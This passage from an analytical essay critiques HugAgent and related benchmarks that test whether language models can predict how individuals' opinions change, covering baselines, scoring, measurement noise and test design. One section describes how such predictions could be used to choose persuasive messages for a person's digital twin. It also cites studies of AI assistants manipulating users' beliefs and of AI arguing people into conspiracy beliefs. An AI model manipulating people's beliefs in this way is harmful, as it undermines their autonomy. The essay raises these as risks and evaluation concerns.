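| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76.04% | 68.61% | 1.18 | 78.73% | 67.39 |
| GPT-4o | 74.66% | 63.11% | 1.29 | 82.27% | 67.29 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 77.17% | 58.96% | 1.40 | 76.88% | 64.71 |
| GPT-5.1 | 73.36% | 67.13% | 1.17 | 80.94% | 64.66 |
| GPT-5-mini | 75.30% | 58.21% | 1.43 | 77.02% | 61.53 |
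| Commonest answer every time | 65.77% | 58.18% | 2.54 | 17.93% | 4.44 |
| Random guessing | 51.89% | 43.12% | 1.88 | 46.74% | 0 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the best model at predicting updates, scoring 17 points below the human ceiling. To test whether this gap depended on who happened to take part, Li and colleagues resampled the 54 participants 1,000 times, allowing repeats, and recalculated every score. The 95% interval for the ceiling started at 80.9%, and no model's interval went above 72.7%, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance differences between participants. For predicting current views, the models' intervals overlapped the human one, so the benchmark can't establish that people are better at that task.

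The ceiling is based on only 13 people, who may have been more careful than the rest. Scoring the models on the same 13 would make the comparison fairer.

A baseline that always guesses the most common answer matched GPT-5-mini on update accuracy and came within a point of Qwen2.5-32B. It fails on the direction of updates because its guess stays the same when a person's view changes. Claude closed 54% of the gap between this baseline and the human ceiling on current views and 38% on updates, while Qwen2.5-32B closed 60% and 3%. Even after allowing for the different kinds of question, this comparison supports Li and colleagues' conclusion that models recover current views reasonably well but struggle with updates.

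A different fixed guess might score higher than 58.18%, because the most common answer isn't always the best guess when anything within one point counts as correct. If 30% of people rate a reason 1, 10% rate it 2, and 20% choose each of 3, 4 and 5, then guessing 1 is correct for 40% of them and guessing 3 is correct for 50%.

Anyone reusing this baseline should also recalculate it, because two of its figures are inconsistent. If 58.18% of guesses are within the band, they are off by at most one point on a five-point scale, and the rest are off by at most four. The average error then can't exceed about 2.25, but the reported average is 2.54. At least one of the figures must come from a different scale or calculation.

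HugAgent also lacks a baseline that repeats each person's first answer. Under the tolerance bands, this baseline would be correct even for people whose answers changed slightly, so it could be harder to beat than always predicting the most common answer.

### Stances are easier than reasons

Each scenario has one question about support and several about reasons, so most of the update items are reason ratings. The models found these harder:

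| | Stance after the scenario | Reason weights after the scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.1% | 67.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 75.9% | 64.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 72.5% | 64.6% |
| GPT-4o | 70.5% | 62.2% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 72.3% | 54.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 69.5% | 54.1% |

The difference is larger than it looks, because a uniform random guess is more likely to fall within one point on a five-point scale than within two points on a ten-point scale. The models also differ more on reasons than on stances. Qwen2.5-32B is slightly better than GPT-4o at predicting how strongly someone will support a policy, but seven points worse at predicting which reasons will matter to them. A test that recorded only stances would rank Qwen2.5-32B above GPT-4o, which is the wrong order for anyone who cares about reasons.

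The models' answers also matched the group better than they matched individuals. Li and colleagues compared the spread of the models' ratings with the spread of people's and found a Jensen–Shannon divergence below 0.10 on every topic and scale, which they describe as close alignment. This result shows inter-agent fidelity only, but the correlation between the models' average scores and people's was mostly between 0.2 and 0.4.

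### How much the ranking depends on the scoring

Narrower bands lower every score. When Li and colleagues required exact matches, Claude's update accuracy fell from 68.6% to 27.4%, which moved it from first place to fifth, while Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from fifth to first with 35.7%. Claude's predictions were often close to the person's answer but not exact. That may be good enough for estimating how a group will react, but not for filling in someone's questionnaire.

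Llama 3.3 70B kept first place on the combined index under every scoring change Li and colleagues tried, including exact matching and different weights. The order below it was less stable. Giving the four parts of the index equal weight produced a rank correlation of only 0.56 with the original order, where 1 would mean no change. Dropping the zoning questions, however, put Claude ahead of Llama. Li and colleagues make no claims about which of two closely ranked systems is better, and the rankings are not a sound basis for a buyer to choose between them.

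The averages also give more weight to people with more scored items. When Li and colleagues calculated each person's accuracy and then averaged across people, Claude's update score fell from 68.6% to 64.7%. This method comes closer to measuring how accurate the model is for a typical person, which is what a user would want to know.

Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-32B and the much larger Qwen-max scored almost the same, and these results need checking before anyone draws conclusions about model size. The models scored 58.82%, 58.96% and 58.86% on updates, and were within a quarter of a point of each other on the current view. The two smaller models also had the same healthcare score and the same variation between runs (56.82% ± 0.41). Size may make no difference to this task, but such close agreement could also come from an error in how the researchers ran the models or recorded their scores.

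### Whether a view changed, and which way

Splitting directional accuracy into its parts shows where the models went wrong. These are the healthcare results:

| | Whether the view changed (D) | Direction, when both changed (S) | Directional accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same people asked again | 80.0% | 96.7% | 91.7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 38.3% | 100% | 81.5% |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 88.9% | 77.0% |
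| Llama 3.3 70B | 68.1% | 80.0% | 76.4% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 33.2% | 84.3% | 69.0% |

Gemini 2.0 Flash has the best directional accuracy of any model on healthcare, although it was usually wrong about whether a person's answer had changed. Llama was right about that far more often but had lower directional accuracy. The formula's weakness therefore affects real results, and a tester should report D and S separately.

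Li and colleagues conclude that the models are "change-averse", tending to predict that a person's view will stay the same. A low D doesn't establish this, because D falls both when a model misses a change and when it predicts one that didn't happen. In zoning, Claude's figures even suggest the opposite. Its D of 61.9% fits 13 correct answers out of 21, and its S of 92.3% fits 12 out of 13. Since S covers only cases where both the person's view and the prediction changed, all 13 of Claude's correct answers about change must have been cases where the person's view changed, and none were correct predictions that a view would stay the same.

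The measure also rests on little data. The published percentages for D are consistent with about 47 healthcare items, 24 surveillance items and 21 zoning items, a small part of the 1,386. S is based on even fewer, so one more wrong answer would have lowered Claude's zoning score for direction by almost eight points.

Predicting the direction may not require much knowledge of the person. GPT-4o's overall directional accuracy was 82.3% when it had a participant's full record and 75.6% when it had only their demographics. For example, if rents fall after a city allows more apartments, most people who change their minds will probably become more supportive. A test of intra-agent fidelity therefore needs scenarios that move people in opposite directions, as the footage announcement did with Ruth and Ines.

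### Longer interviews don't improve the prediction

Li and colleagues expected accuracy to rise with the length of the interview until it levelled off. This happened, roughly, for current views but not for updates:

| Question-and-answer pairs in the prompt | 5 | 10 | Full interview |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, current view | 71.7% | 70.7% | 74.7% |
| GPT-4o, update | 64.2% | 64.2% | 63.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, current view | 63.9% | 65.4% | 70.0% |
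| Gemini 2.0 Flash, update | 62.6% | 62.0% | 60.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, current view | 68.8% | 73.0% | 77.2% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, update | 61.8% | 60.7% | 59.0% |

In a separate test of another model, Qwen-plus, interview length made no difference to update accuracy in 43% of the 162 combinations of participant and topic. The full interview was the single best length for only two of the 54 participants on each topic.

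The most useful answers come early in the interview. For 23 participants in the surveillance test, Li and colleagues kept the first seven answers and replaced the rest with questions and answers about the weather. The model's accuracy stayed about the same and sometimes rose slightly. When they removed the first seven answers and kept the rest, accuracy dropped by a large amount. On healthcare and surveillance, longer interviews made the model more confident in its wrong predictions.

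Li and colleagues suggest that later material distracts models from the evidence that matters. Another possible cause is the quality of the later questions. In one published interview on zoning, the first ten questions cover housing costs, transport, the role of government and other separate subjects. After that, the chatbot mostly asks how one factor or another affects support for upzoning, including a factor it calls "Negative Effect". The participant repeatedly answers with the same worry about crime and complains of having already said so. An interviewer who asked about new subjects or small hypothetical changes might get more useful answers in the second half.

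A model can predict about as well from a few relevant interview answers as from the whole interview. Li and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-32B only the five answers most relevant to each question. Update accuracy was 51.9% when a simple search chose the answers by matching words, and 59.2% when the search matched meaning, about the same as the 59.0% from the full interview. Putting those five answers in front of the full interview raised accuracy to 62.3%. For someone building a delegate, better selection looks like an easier improvement than a longer interview, though the gain is only about three points.

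### Swapping the records

A good score could come from knowledge of the person, from the topic of the interview, or from having more text. Li and colleagues tried to separate these with several controls. One gave the model the same person's interview on another topic, another gave it a different person's interview on the same topic, and a third gave it only demographics.

| Information about the participant | GPT-4o, update | GPT-4o, state | Qwen2.5-32B, update | Qwen2.5-32B, state |
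|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own record, same topic | 63.11% | 74.66% | 58.96% | 77.17% |
| Own record, another topic | 44.64% | 58.56% | 33.13% | 55.76% |
| Demographics alone | 39.83% | 58.49% | 32.12% | 50.92% |
| Another person's record, same topic | 39.30% | 54.45% | 38.16% | 60.44% |

Compared with demographics alone, the person's own record on the topic raises accuracy on updates by about 23 points for GPT-4o and 27 for Qwen. Li and colleagues take this as evidence that the models use individual information and don't just fall back on a population prior. The models clearly do use the record, but demographics alone are a poor baseline. With only those, both models do worse than random guessing (43.12%) and far worse than always giving the most common answer (58.18%). Most of GPT-4o's 23-point gain only makes up for a bad guess about the population. With the record, GPT-4o beats always giving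 the most common answer by five points, and Qwen by less than one.

The models may guess poorly without a record because they treat every plausible reason as important. The participant in the camera example gave two of the three listed reasons the lowest possible weight. A model without that person's record might well give them 3 or 4.

A swap test gives the model another person's interview in place of the right one. The resulting drop in accuracy shows that not just any interview on the topic will do. It can't show how the model uses the right interview, because even a perfect simulator's accuracy would drop. If it received Marek's interview under Ruth's name, it would predict Marek's responses rather than Ruth's.

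The test across topics more directly measures whether a model can reproduce one person's reasoning. If a model had learned how Ruth thinks, her interview on healthcare should help it predict her views on cameras. Li and colleagues found little sign that such interviews helped, and conclude that the models match material within a topic without forming a consistent picture of the person.

Qwen's results fit that reading well. Qwen did five points better on both tasks with a stranger's record on the right topic than with the person's own record on the wrong one. In the worst case, using someone's surveillance interview to predict their zoning updates reduced Qwen's accuracy from 62.25% to 24.84%.

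The results for GPT-4o are less clear. The person's own record on another topic beat a stranger's record on the right topic by five points on updates and four on the current view. It also beat demographics by five points on updates, but by almost nothing on the current view. GPT-4o may therefore have carried something about the person across topics. The combined index suggests the opposite, with 9.6 for the record on another topic and 27.0 for demographics alone, so a claim about whether a model transfers needs to name the measure used.

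### Would a person do better across topics?

A low score across topics counts against a model only if the task is possible, and Li and colleagues didn't test whether human judges could do it. Their human ceiling comes from people answering the same questions again. This shows that people's answers are fairly stable, but not that anyone could infer Ruth's view of cameras from her view of healthcare. Models may score low because a person's views on one topic are a poor guide to their views on another.

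Li and colleagues argue that transfer is possible, citing a participant whose concern for safety runs through all three topics. They also report results for four individuals, with five runs of GPT-4o for each. They say the order was strict in every run, with GPT-4o doing best when given the person's record on the topic, second best with their record on another topic, and worst with no record. The figures include some ties, so the order isn't strict, and four people are too few to show how common such transfer is.

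Shared values don't always determine the answer either. The participant in the zoning interview puts safety first and fears that cheaper apartments will bring crime, but also wants as little government involvement as possible. The interview doesn't show which matters more to the participant, so someone who had read only this interview might expect either strong support for surveillance cameras or opposition to them.

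There is also a simpler explanation for much of the drop. The zoning interview opens with a question about how far the person supports upzoning, so a record on the right topic contains their starting stance in their own words. According to the benchmark's description, the full record also includes survey answers. An interview on another topic leaves out the starting stance, which Pohl found to be the most useful information in the prompt. The swap therefore removes both the person's position on the topic and whatever the interview reveals about how they think.

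Three changes would make the test more informative:

- **Keep the starting view.** The model would always receive the person's first stance and reason weights on the topic. Only the interview would vary, so a drop in accuracy would have to come from the interview.
- **Add human judges.** Several readers would study the same interview on another topic and predict the same answers. If they also scored around 45%, there would be little reason to blame the model.
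- **Check whether the answers are related.** A simple statistical model could test whether people's answers on healthcare predict their answers on cameras at all. It would need far more than 54 people.

Until someone runs such a test, HugAgent supports a narrower conclusion than the one drawn in its paper. These models gain a lot from a person's record on the same topic and little or nothing from their record on another. We don't know whether a better model could make more use of the second kind of record. Even so, a delegate that has interviewed its user only about healthcare should not vote for them on zoning.

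### Newer models

The models in the published HugAgent results all date from 2024 and 2025, and there appear to be no published runs with later ones. Among the models tested, newer ones weren't reliably better. GPT-5.1 beat GPT-4o on update accuracy, but GPT-5-mini did worse than GPT-4o on both update accuracy and direction.

The closest later evidence comes from an experiment by Pohl and colleagues, in which a model's capability was also a poor guide to its accuracy. The lightweight Gemini 3 Flash made no larger errors than Claude Opus 4.6, although within a model family, larger models made smaller errors. Models may therefore be improving more slowly or less evenly at predicting individuals than at mathematics or programming, but neither study shows how a current model would perform on HugAgent.

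Pohl's models changed their stance more often than people did, while Li and colleagues describe theirs as reluctant to change. This apparent disagreement may partly reflect the strength of the evidence. Most people kept their views after three Reddit comments, whereas a HugAgent scenario can lower someone's rent by 15%. A model that changes its answer about equally often in both settings would therefore appear to change too often in the first and too rarely in the second. Researchers could test this by showing the same people weak and strong evidence, then comparing how much more often the people and their simulations respond to the strong evidence. They would also have to account for random variation in people's answers and for the difference between imagining a rent cut and getting one.

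### Using the predictions to change someone's mind

A model that can predict b′ from b and e can also help someone choose e. A campaign that wants Ruth to support the cameras could try a hundred announcements on her digital twin and send her the one that most increases the twin's support. This would only require repeating the prediction that HugAgent scores. The reason weights would make the search easier, because the campaign could see from them that it should talk to Ruth about privacy and to Marek about police costs.

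Li and colleagues write that the benchmark "must not be used to persuade people, target individuals, or change anyone's beliefs". They removed identifying details from the data and limited its use to research on evaluating individual reasoning. But the code, which includes the interview chatbot, has an MIT licence, which places almost no limits on its use. The terms therefore protect the 54 participants' records better than they protect anyone a campaign might interview with the same chatbot.

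*The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) tests whether models can predict how far a manipulative conversation with an AI assistant will shift someone's belief. The model receives a statement, the person's initial agreement with it on a scale from 0 to 100, and the whole conversation, then predicts the final rating. In one version, it also receives a profile that includes the person's income, relationships, personality and trust in AI. Such predictions could help a company notice that its assistant is manipulating a user, but they could also help someone manipulate people more effectively, and the accuracy score would be the same in both cases.

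## Why change within a person is hard to score

HugAgent and *The Hidden Puppet Master* both measure how much a person's view changed by the difference between their two answers, but some of that difference is noise. If Ruth rates the street cameras 7 on Monday and 6 on Thursday, she may have reconsidered, but she may also have been in a different mood, read the question differently or never had a firm preference between 6 and 7. No model can predict this noise, so a tester has to know how much of it the scores contain before deciding that a model did badly.

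### Answers that change when views don't

Zaller and Feldman (1992) describe interviews in which the same people answered the same questions six months apart. Only 45% to 55% gave the same answer both times, and about 30% would have done so by chance.

In a 1964 paper, the political scientist Philip Converse used repeated interviews with American voters over four years. On a typical policy question, about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 10 expected if everyone had tossed a coin. Converse also found that people's answers in the first interview predicted their answers in the third about as well as their answers in the second did. If people had changed their minds for good between interviews, the second answers would have predicted the third better. On the most abstract question, about the role of government in areas like housing, the answers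 almost perfectly fitted a simple model in which some people had a fixed opinion and everyone else answered at random.

Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, turned this comparison into a test. They applied it to 183 measures of attitudes and behaviour from the General Social Survey, which for a time interviewed the same adults three times over four years. For each measure, they predicted the third answer from the first two:

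y₃ = α + φβy₂ + (1 − φ)βy₁

Here α is a constant, β shows how well the two earlier answers together predict the third, and φ is the share of the weight given to the more recent one. If people have settled views and their answers only scatter around those views, both earlier answers are equally useful and φ is 0.5. If changes last, φ rises towards 1. Most estimates of φ fell between 0.5 and 0.6, and 75 of the 183 measures showed no evidence of lasting change.

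One question asked whether a woman pregnant as a result of rape should be able to get a legal abortion. Of 2,259 people, 257 changed their answer between the first and second interviews. If all of these changes had been noise or passing shifts, about half of the 257 (129) should have kept the new answer in the third interview, but 147 did. Kiley and Vaisey count the surplus of 18, under 1% of the sample, as evidence of lasting change. That is probably too low, because everyone who had changed for good would have kept the new answer, and only the others would have split in half. That gives about 37 lasting changes, or 1.6% of the sample. Even so, at least 85% of the recorded changes didn't reflect a lasting change of mind.

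Kiley and Vaisey estimated that under 1% of people changed lastingly on most measures, and never more than 5%. Gay rights was an exception, probably because party leaders were changing their positions at the time and it was constantly in the news. In *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, Vaisey and Kiley (2021) repeated the analysis with a different statistical method, treating each panel separately. A model of settled views fit the data better in 71% of 536 cases and a model of lasting change in 16%, while the rest were inconclusive.

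Adults may still change their minds in ways these results don't capture. The 2020 method can't distinguish an error from a real change that later wore off, and if everybody moved the same way by the same amount, the constant α would absorb it. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) cites growing evidence from longer panels that attitudes shift after major life events. *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture* attributes the disagreement to researchers asking whether people change instead of how much.

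When the same people take an ordinary survey twice, many of their answers change, but few of those changes reflect a change of mind. A model that fails to predict the changed answers might therefore miss very few real changes in opinion.

Simulated people's answers also vary when nothing has happened to change them. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) measured how often answers crossed the midpoint of the scale when a question was repeated with no event in between. Real respondents crossed it 8.1% of the time over ten days. Standard simulated people running on a Qwen model crossed it 14.9% to 18.1% of the time, so a panel of them would have shown a good deal of opinion change that never took place. The paper's own method lowered the rate to 7.4%. On a Gemma model, the same method lowered it to 0.4%, making the simulated people far steadier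 than real ones.

Matching the rate at which people switch sides shows only that the twins are accurate as a group, because a twin that switches at random 8% of the time will rarely switch when the person it models does.

### The reliability of a change score

Reliability is the share of variation in a set of scores that comes from real differences between people. The reliability of a change score depends on the reliability of the first measurement (r₁), the reliability of the second (r₂), and the correlation between the two sets of answers (c).

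Suppose each answer is the person's true view that day plus noise, and the noise is independent between the two days. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that answers have a variance of 1 on both days.

1. The variance of a difference is the sum of the two variances minus twice their covariance. For the recorded change, this is 1 + 1 − 2c, or 2 − 2c.
2. The true views have variances of r₁ and r₂. Their covariance is still c, because unrelated noise adds nothing to it. The variance of the true change is therefore r₁ + r₂ − 2c.
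3. Dividing the true variance by the recorded variance gives the reliability:

reliability of change = (r₁ + r₂ − 2c) / (2 − 2c)

If two measurements each have a reliability of 0.85 and they correlate at 0.75, the reliability of the change between them is 0.20 / 0.50, or 0.40. So 60% of the variation in the change is noise, even though each measurement is good. Subtracting one answer from the other removes most of what they share, which is mainly the person's stable view, but leaves the noise from both.

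The correlation between true change and recorded change is the square root of the reliability, or about 0.63 in this example. Even a model that predicted each person's true change perfectly would therefore score only about 0.63, so a score of 0.50 would be very good.

The table keeps both reliabilities at 0.85 and varies the correlation between the two sets of answers:

| Correlation between first and second answers | Reliability of change | Best correlation for a perfect predictor of true change |
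|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.63 |
| 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.79 |
| 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.87 |

In the top row, nobody's view has moved relative to anyone else's, so the recorded differences between people's changes are all noise.

If answers on a ten-point scale have a standard deviation of 2 and a reliability of 0.85, noise alone produces changes with a standard deviation of about 1.1 points. Ruth's fall from 7 to 3 is far larger than noise would usually produce, but a move from 7 to 6 is well within that range. A test that counts every one-point move as a belief update is mostly scoring noise.

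### Should anyone use change scores?

Cronbach and Furby (1970), in *How We Should Measure "Change"*, thought that researchers should almost never calculate change scores. Their main objection was that a change score contains the error in the first measurement with its sign reversed. Someone who answers too low the first time will probably appear to rise, so selecting the people who changed most tends to select people whose first scores were too low or too high. They also doubted that the two scores always measure the same thing. In learning a physical skill, for example, early scores depend partly on understanding the instructions and later ones more on coordination, so the difference between them doesn't measure any one thing.

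They advised researchers to predict the second score from the first score and whatever else they know about the person. A tester of digital twins can do this by having the model predict Ruth's second answer and checking how much the model's prediction adds to one based on her first answer alone.

Rogosa and Willett replied in 1983. In Harvard Graduate School of Education's *Selected Papers on the Measurement of Change*, Willett summarises their paper as disputing the "standard myth" that difference scores are always unreliable. The numerator of the reliability formula is the variance of true change, so reliability depends on how much true change varies between people. *Critique of Difference Scores* gives the simplest case against change scores, in which true views don't change and reliability is zero, and notes that the conclusion depends on that assumption. With the noise in the ten-point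 example, reliability is 0.45 if true changes have a standard deviation of one point and 0.77 if they have a standard deviation of two.

Williams and Zimmerman (1996), in *Are Simple Gain Scores Obsolete?*, add that critics had been relying on an unfavourable version of the formula. When the two measurements are equally reliable, assuming equal variances gives the lowest possible reliability for the change. If k is the first standard deviation divided by the second, the general formula is

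reliability of change = (k·r₁ + r₂/k − 2c) / (k + r₂⁰/k − 2c), where r₂⁰ = 1

The denominator is therefore k + 1/k − 2c. If an announcement divides a town so sharply that the spread of answers doubles, k is 0.5, and the reliability in the earlier example rises from 0.40 to 0.625. Williams and Zimmerman also question the assumption that noise on the two occasions is unrelated. When the two measurements are close together in time, the same mood or misreading can affect both, and most of that shared noise cancels in the subtraction. If the noise on the two occasions correlates at 0.5, the reliability in the earlier example is 0.70.

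Each side is right about a different situation. Suppose an announcement lowers everyone's true support by exactly two points. The average effect is large and easy to measure, but the change scores can't distinguish one person from another because everyone changed by the same amount. If the announcement instead lowers Ruth's support by four points and raises Ines's by one, the scores become informative about how people differ. The reliability of a question's change scores depends on what the intervention did to the people in the study, so a tester can't look it up and reuse it.

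Some interventions affect some people much more than others. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), an AI argued with participants against a conspiracy theory. Their belief fell by an average of 12.1 points from 55 out of 100, and 16% of them moved by 40 points or more. When the AI argued for the theory instead, belief rose by a similar average, 13.6 points, but only 7% moved that far. The fall in belief was therefore concentrated in fewer people than the rise, which came mostly from small changes in many people.

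### Three simple guesses

Noise limits how high a model can score. A model also fails if it scores no better than simple guesses, which can be surprisingly good at predicting change.

Suppose ten residents hear the announcement about footage. One lowers their support by four points, another lowers theirs by three, and the other eight don't change theirs. A no-change baseline predicts that everyone will repeat their first answer. An average-effect baseline predicts that everyone's support will fall by 0.7 points, the group's average change. A model predicts a three-point drop for each of the two people who changed, but also a two-point drop for four people who didn't.

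| | Exactly right | Average error | Root-mean-square error | Correlation with real change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 80% | 0.70 | 1.58 | none |
| Average effect | 0% | 1.12 | 1.42 | none |
| Model | 50% | 0.90 | 1.30 | 0.66 |

The no-change guess scores better than the model on accuracy and average error, even though it misses the only two people whose views changed and the model identifies both. The model scores better on root-mean-square error. Correlation is undefined for both baselines because each predicts the same change for everyone.

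When few people change, a tester who reports only accuracy will reward models for predicting no change. Here it would be more useful to report that the model identified both people who changed and wrongly predicted change for four of the eight who didn't.

The third baseline uses regression to the mean, the tendency for an unusually high first answer to be followed by a lower one. The same effect may have exaggerated conformity in Proma's study. If the average is 5 and the two sets of answers correlate at 0.75, the best guess for someone who first answered 9 is 5 + 0.75 × (9 − 5), or 8. This guess requires no other knowledge of the person, and nothing needs to have happened between the two answers.

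A program given only people's first answers could also score respectably by predicting that high ones would fall and low ones would rise. In the earlier example, its predictions would correlate with recorded change at 0.35, more than half of the 0.63 available to a perfect predictor of true change. A model that receives the first answer can score above 0.63, because it can use the noise in that answer as well as the true change. If it had a person's true view at both times and the recorded first answer, it would reach 0.84. A score above the supposed ceiling of 0.63 therefore isn't proof of an error.

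All three guesses are versions of one equation:

predicted second answer = a + b × first answer

Setting a = 0 and b = 1 predicts no change. Setting a to the average change and keeping b at 1 gives the average-effect guess, while a value of b below 1 pulls answers towards the middle. A tester can estimate a and b from the other participants and use the result as a single, tougher baseline. This requires other people's second answers, which a tester has but a forecaster might not have in advance.

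In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, models' predictions correlated with people's actual shifts in belief at roughly 0.3 to 0.5. The models had each person's first rating, so part of that correlation could come from regression to the mean. The median shift was close to zero, so always guessing no change would be hard to beat on average error. Adding a personal profile made little difference. The models may still have real skill at reading the conversation, but to show that they understand the individual, they would have to do better than a prediction based on the first rating alone.

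Forecasts of whole populations show how much a score can depend on whether it measures levels or changes. *Uncovering Salience-Driven Dynamics in Consumer Confidence with Generative Social Simulation* (Lin, Yin and colleagues, 2026) used a system called ConsumerSim to simulate American households and compared the results with an official monthly index of consumer confidence. ConsumerSim's correlation with the level of the index was 0.975. Repeating the previous month's figure scored 0.967, so the level hardly distinguishes a detailed simulation from no forecast at all. On month-to-month changes, ConsumerSim's correlation was 0.48. A random forest, a standard machine-learning method, scored 0.966 on the level but 0.02 on changes.

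The difference was largest in ten of the 147 months, which accounted for 41% of the squared monthly variation. In those months, the no-change guess and the best statistical methods captured at most 8% of the movement, while ConsumerSim captured 46%. A test of individuals could likewise report results separately for people who changed a lot.

### How long to wait, and how much to ask

The time between two measurements affects both the noise and the amount of real change. If a tester repeats a question after ten minutes, people may remember their answer and repeat it. After six months, some will have changed their minds, and the tester will mistake this for noise. Kiley and Vaisey describe two further effects of repeated surveys. Some people try to stay consistent with their earlier answers even though their views have changed, while others form firmer views because the survey made them think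 about the subject.

No gap between the two answers avoids all of these problems, but a control group helps. Its members answer twice, at the same interval as everyone else, without receiving the new information. If their answers change almost as much as those of the people who received it, the new information explains little of the recorded change. The interval has to match because a retest after two weeks, such as the one behind HugAgent's human ceiling, may overstate the noise between two answers given in one sitting.

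A third measurement shows whether a change lasted. In a 1989 paper, Willett shows that adding one or two rounds of measurement to a before-and-after design can make measures of individual change much more reliable.

Asking more questions on each occasion helps too. Suppose a single question has a reliability of 0.5 and people's true views before and after correlate at 0.88, as they do in the example above. Averaging several questions about the same view, each with its own independent noise, gives these results:

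| Questions on each occasion | Reliability of the average | Reliability of change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.11 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

With one question, the test can barely detect individual change. In real data, Kiley and Vaisey saw a similar benefit from using several questions. Combining related questions into scales made people's answers more consistent without altering the estimated amount of lasting change.

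Asking several questions also lets a tester measure the reliability of change instead of assuming it. Cronbach and Furby define this reliability as the correlation between two independent measurements of the change. The tester can ask two similar questions about cameras before the announcement and again afterwards, then correlate the change on one with the change on the other. If people answer both questions in one sitting, a passing mood will affect both answers and make the correlation somewhat too high.

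Asking each person more questions doesn't make up for having too few people. With 54 participants, the number in HugAgent, a correlation of 0.30 has a 95% interval from about 0.04 to 0.53. With 1,000, the interval runs from 0.24 to 0.36. If one person in ten changes their mind, a sample of 54 contains only five or six people whose change a model could predict. Asking all 54 participants 20 questions each produces more than a thousand rows of data, but the number of people who changed is still five or six.

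### Imagined change and real change

HugAgent's participants read about a fall in rents and estimated how they would feel. People can be wrong about how they would react, so a model that predicts these estimates may not predict how the participants would react if rents actually fell. The human retest doesn't rule this out, since someone can give the same mistaken estimate twice.

A scenario can also change what the question refers to. Ruth might give 7 to cameras that keep footage for two days and, on the same afternoon, 3 to cameras that keep it for years. She has judged two different policies, and her views about safety and privacy need not have changed. Kiley and Vaisey found this in answers about confidence in the leadership of the US executive branch. In the 2008–2012 panel, the president changed between the first two interviews and φ was 0.95, which looks like a lot of lasting change.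 In the 2010–2014 panel, the president stayed the same and φ was 0.57. Many people in the earlier panel may have applied the same standards to a different president.

This is an objection to using scenario scores as evidence that a model can predict how Ruth's opinions will develop. It doesn't matter for a delegate that votes on a proposal, because the delegate has to predict what Ruth thinks of that proposal, whether or not her answer counts as a change of mind.

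A study could compare people's predicted reactions with their actual ones. Before a city decides on its cameras, researchers would ask residents what they would think if it kept the footage for years, and a model would make its own prediction. If the city adopted the policy, the researchers would ask the residents again a week later and six months later. Each resident's own forecast would serve as a baseline for the model's. If Ruth expected to drop to 3 but dropped to 5, a model that predicted 5 would have forecast her reaction better than she did.

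### Data on change that happened

Researchers have many records of real people answering more than once, but records that combine reliable measures, a known event and individual answers are hard to find.

Panel surveys are strongest on measurement. *Beyond Shared Thresholds* (2026), which proposes a statistical model of changing attitudes, uses three scales from the GESIS Panel. One has ten questions on the energy transition, which respondents answered in 12 waves. These repeated answers are enough to distinguish a trend in one person from one unusual set of answers. But many things happen between waves, and the survey doesn't record which of them reached a given respondent, so a tester can't easily specify e, the new evidence.

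In experiments with AI conversations, the transcript contains exactly what each person read. *The Hidden Puppet Master* cites a 2024 experiment by Costello and colleagues as evidence that AI advice can shift beliefs durably. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) have put online the data and code from a newer set of experiments, reported in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*. A tester could give a model each person's first rating and the conversation, then score its prediction of the later ratings. Conspiracy beliefs may not behave like views on zoning, though, because someone who learns that a factual claim is false has a reason to drop it that doesn't depend much on their values.

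Deliberative polls survey a sample of citizens before and after they study and discuss an issue, which is closer to the situation a political delegate would face. *The Hidden Puppet Master* describes work by Hewitt and colleagues in which conversations with AI moved opinions in the same direction as these polls had. This agreement is between groups, and the published results of the Korean reactor panel also allow only group comparisons.

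Few studies have tested models on such records person by person. Pohl's Reddit experiment, DEBATE and *The Hidden Puppet Master* did so with real reactions, but measured them within a single study session or soon after the intervention. *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?* (2026) describes the simulation of longitudinal studies as unsolved. It identifies only one shared challenge in predicting the results of such a study, which concerned the life outcomes of at-risk children, not opinions.

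ConsumerSim comes closest to the test this problem needs. In a preregistered study, Lin and colleagues surveyed 1,034 American adults three times between September and November 2026. The model can't have memorised the answers, because they didn't exist when it was built. Lin and colleagues compare individual predictions with a no-change guess, a regression-to-the-mean guess and predictions made for a different person. They report that individuals updated their views during prominent public events. But consumer confidence is partly a report on someone's own finances, so a person whose household loses income may change their answer without changing any of their opinions.

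### A checklist for claims about predicting change

1. **What changed?** Find out whether people reacted to something that happened or estimated how they would react, and whether the second question was still about the same thing.
2. **How much do answers move on their own?** Look for a control group that answered twice over the same interval with no intervention.
3. **How reliable is the change score?** A correlation of 0.4 is poor if 0.9 was possible and good if the limit was 0.5. The reliability of the separate answers isn't enough to tell.
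4. **Does the model beat a prediction from the first answer?** The comparison should allow for no change, the average effect and regression to the mean.
5. **How many people moved?** Ask for the share of them the model found, the share of the others it wrongly expected to move, and how often it got the direction right.
6. **Is the score about individuals?** A correct average shift, or a realistic number of people switching sides, is a result about the group.
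7. **Does the right person's record help?** Accuracy should fall when the model receives someone else's record but keeps the correct first answer.
8. **Did the change last?** Without a later measurement, the claim covers only the first reaction.

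## Testing the reasons as well as the answer

As in the earlier example of free storage, a digital twin can predict a change in Ruth's support for street cameras while relying on reasons she doesn't have. To test whether the twin uses Ruth's reasons, a tester needs either a proposal that affects the two sets of reasons differently or other evidence about her reasons.

### The same answers from different reasons

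Suppose Ruth judges any plan for the cameras by adding up its effects:

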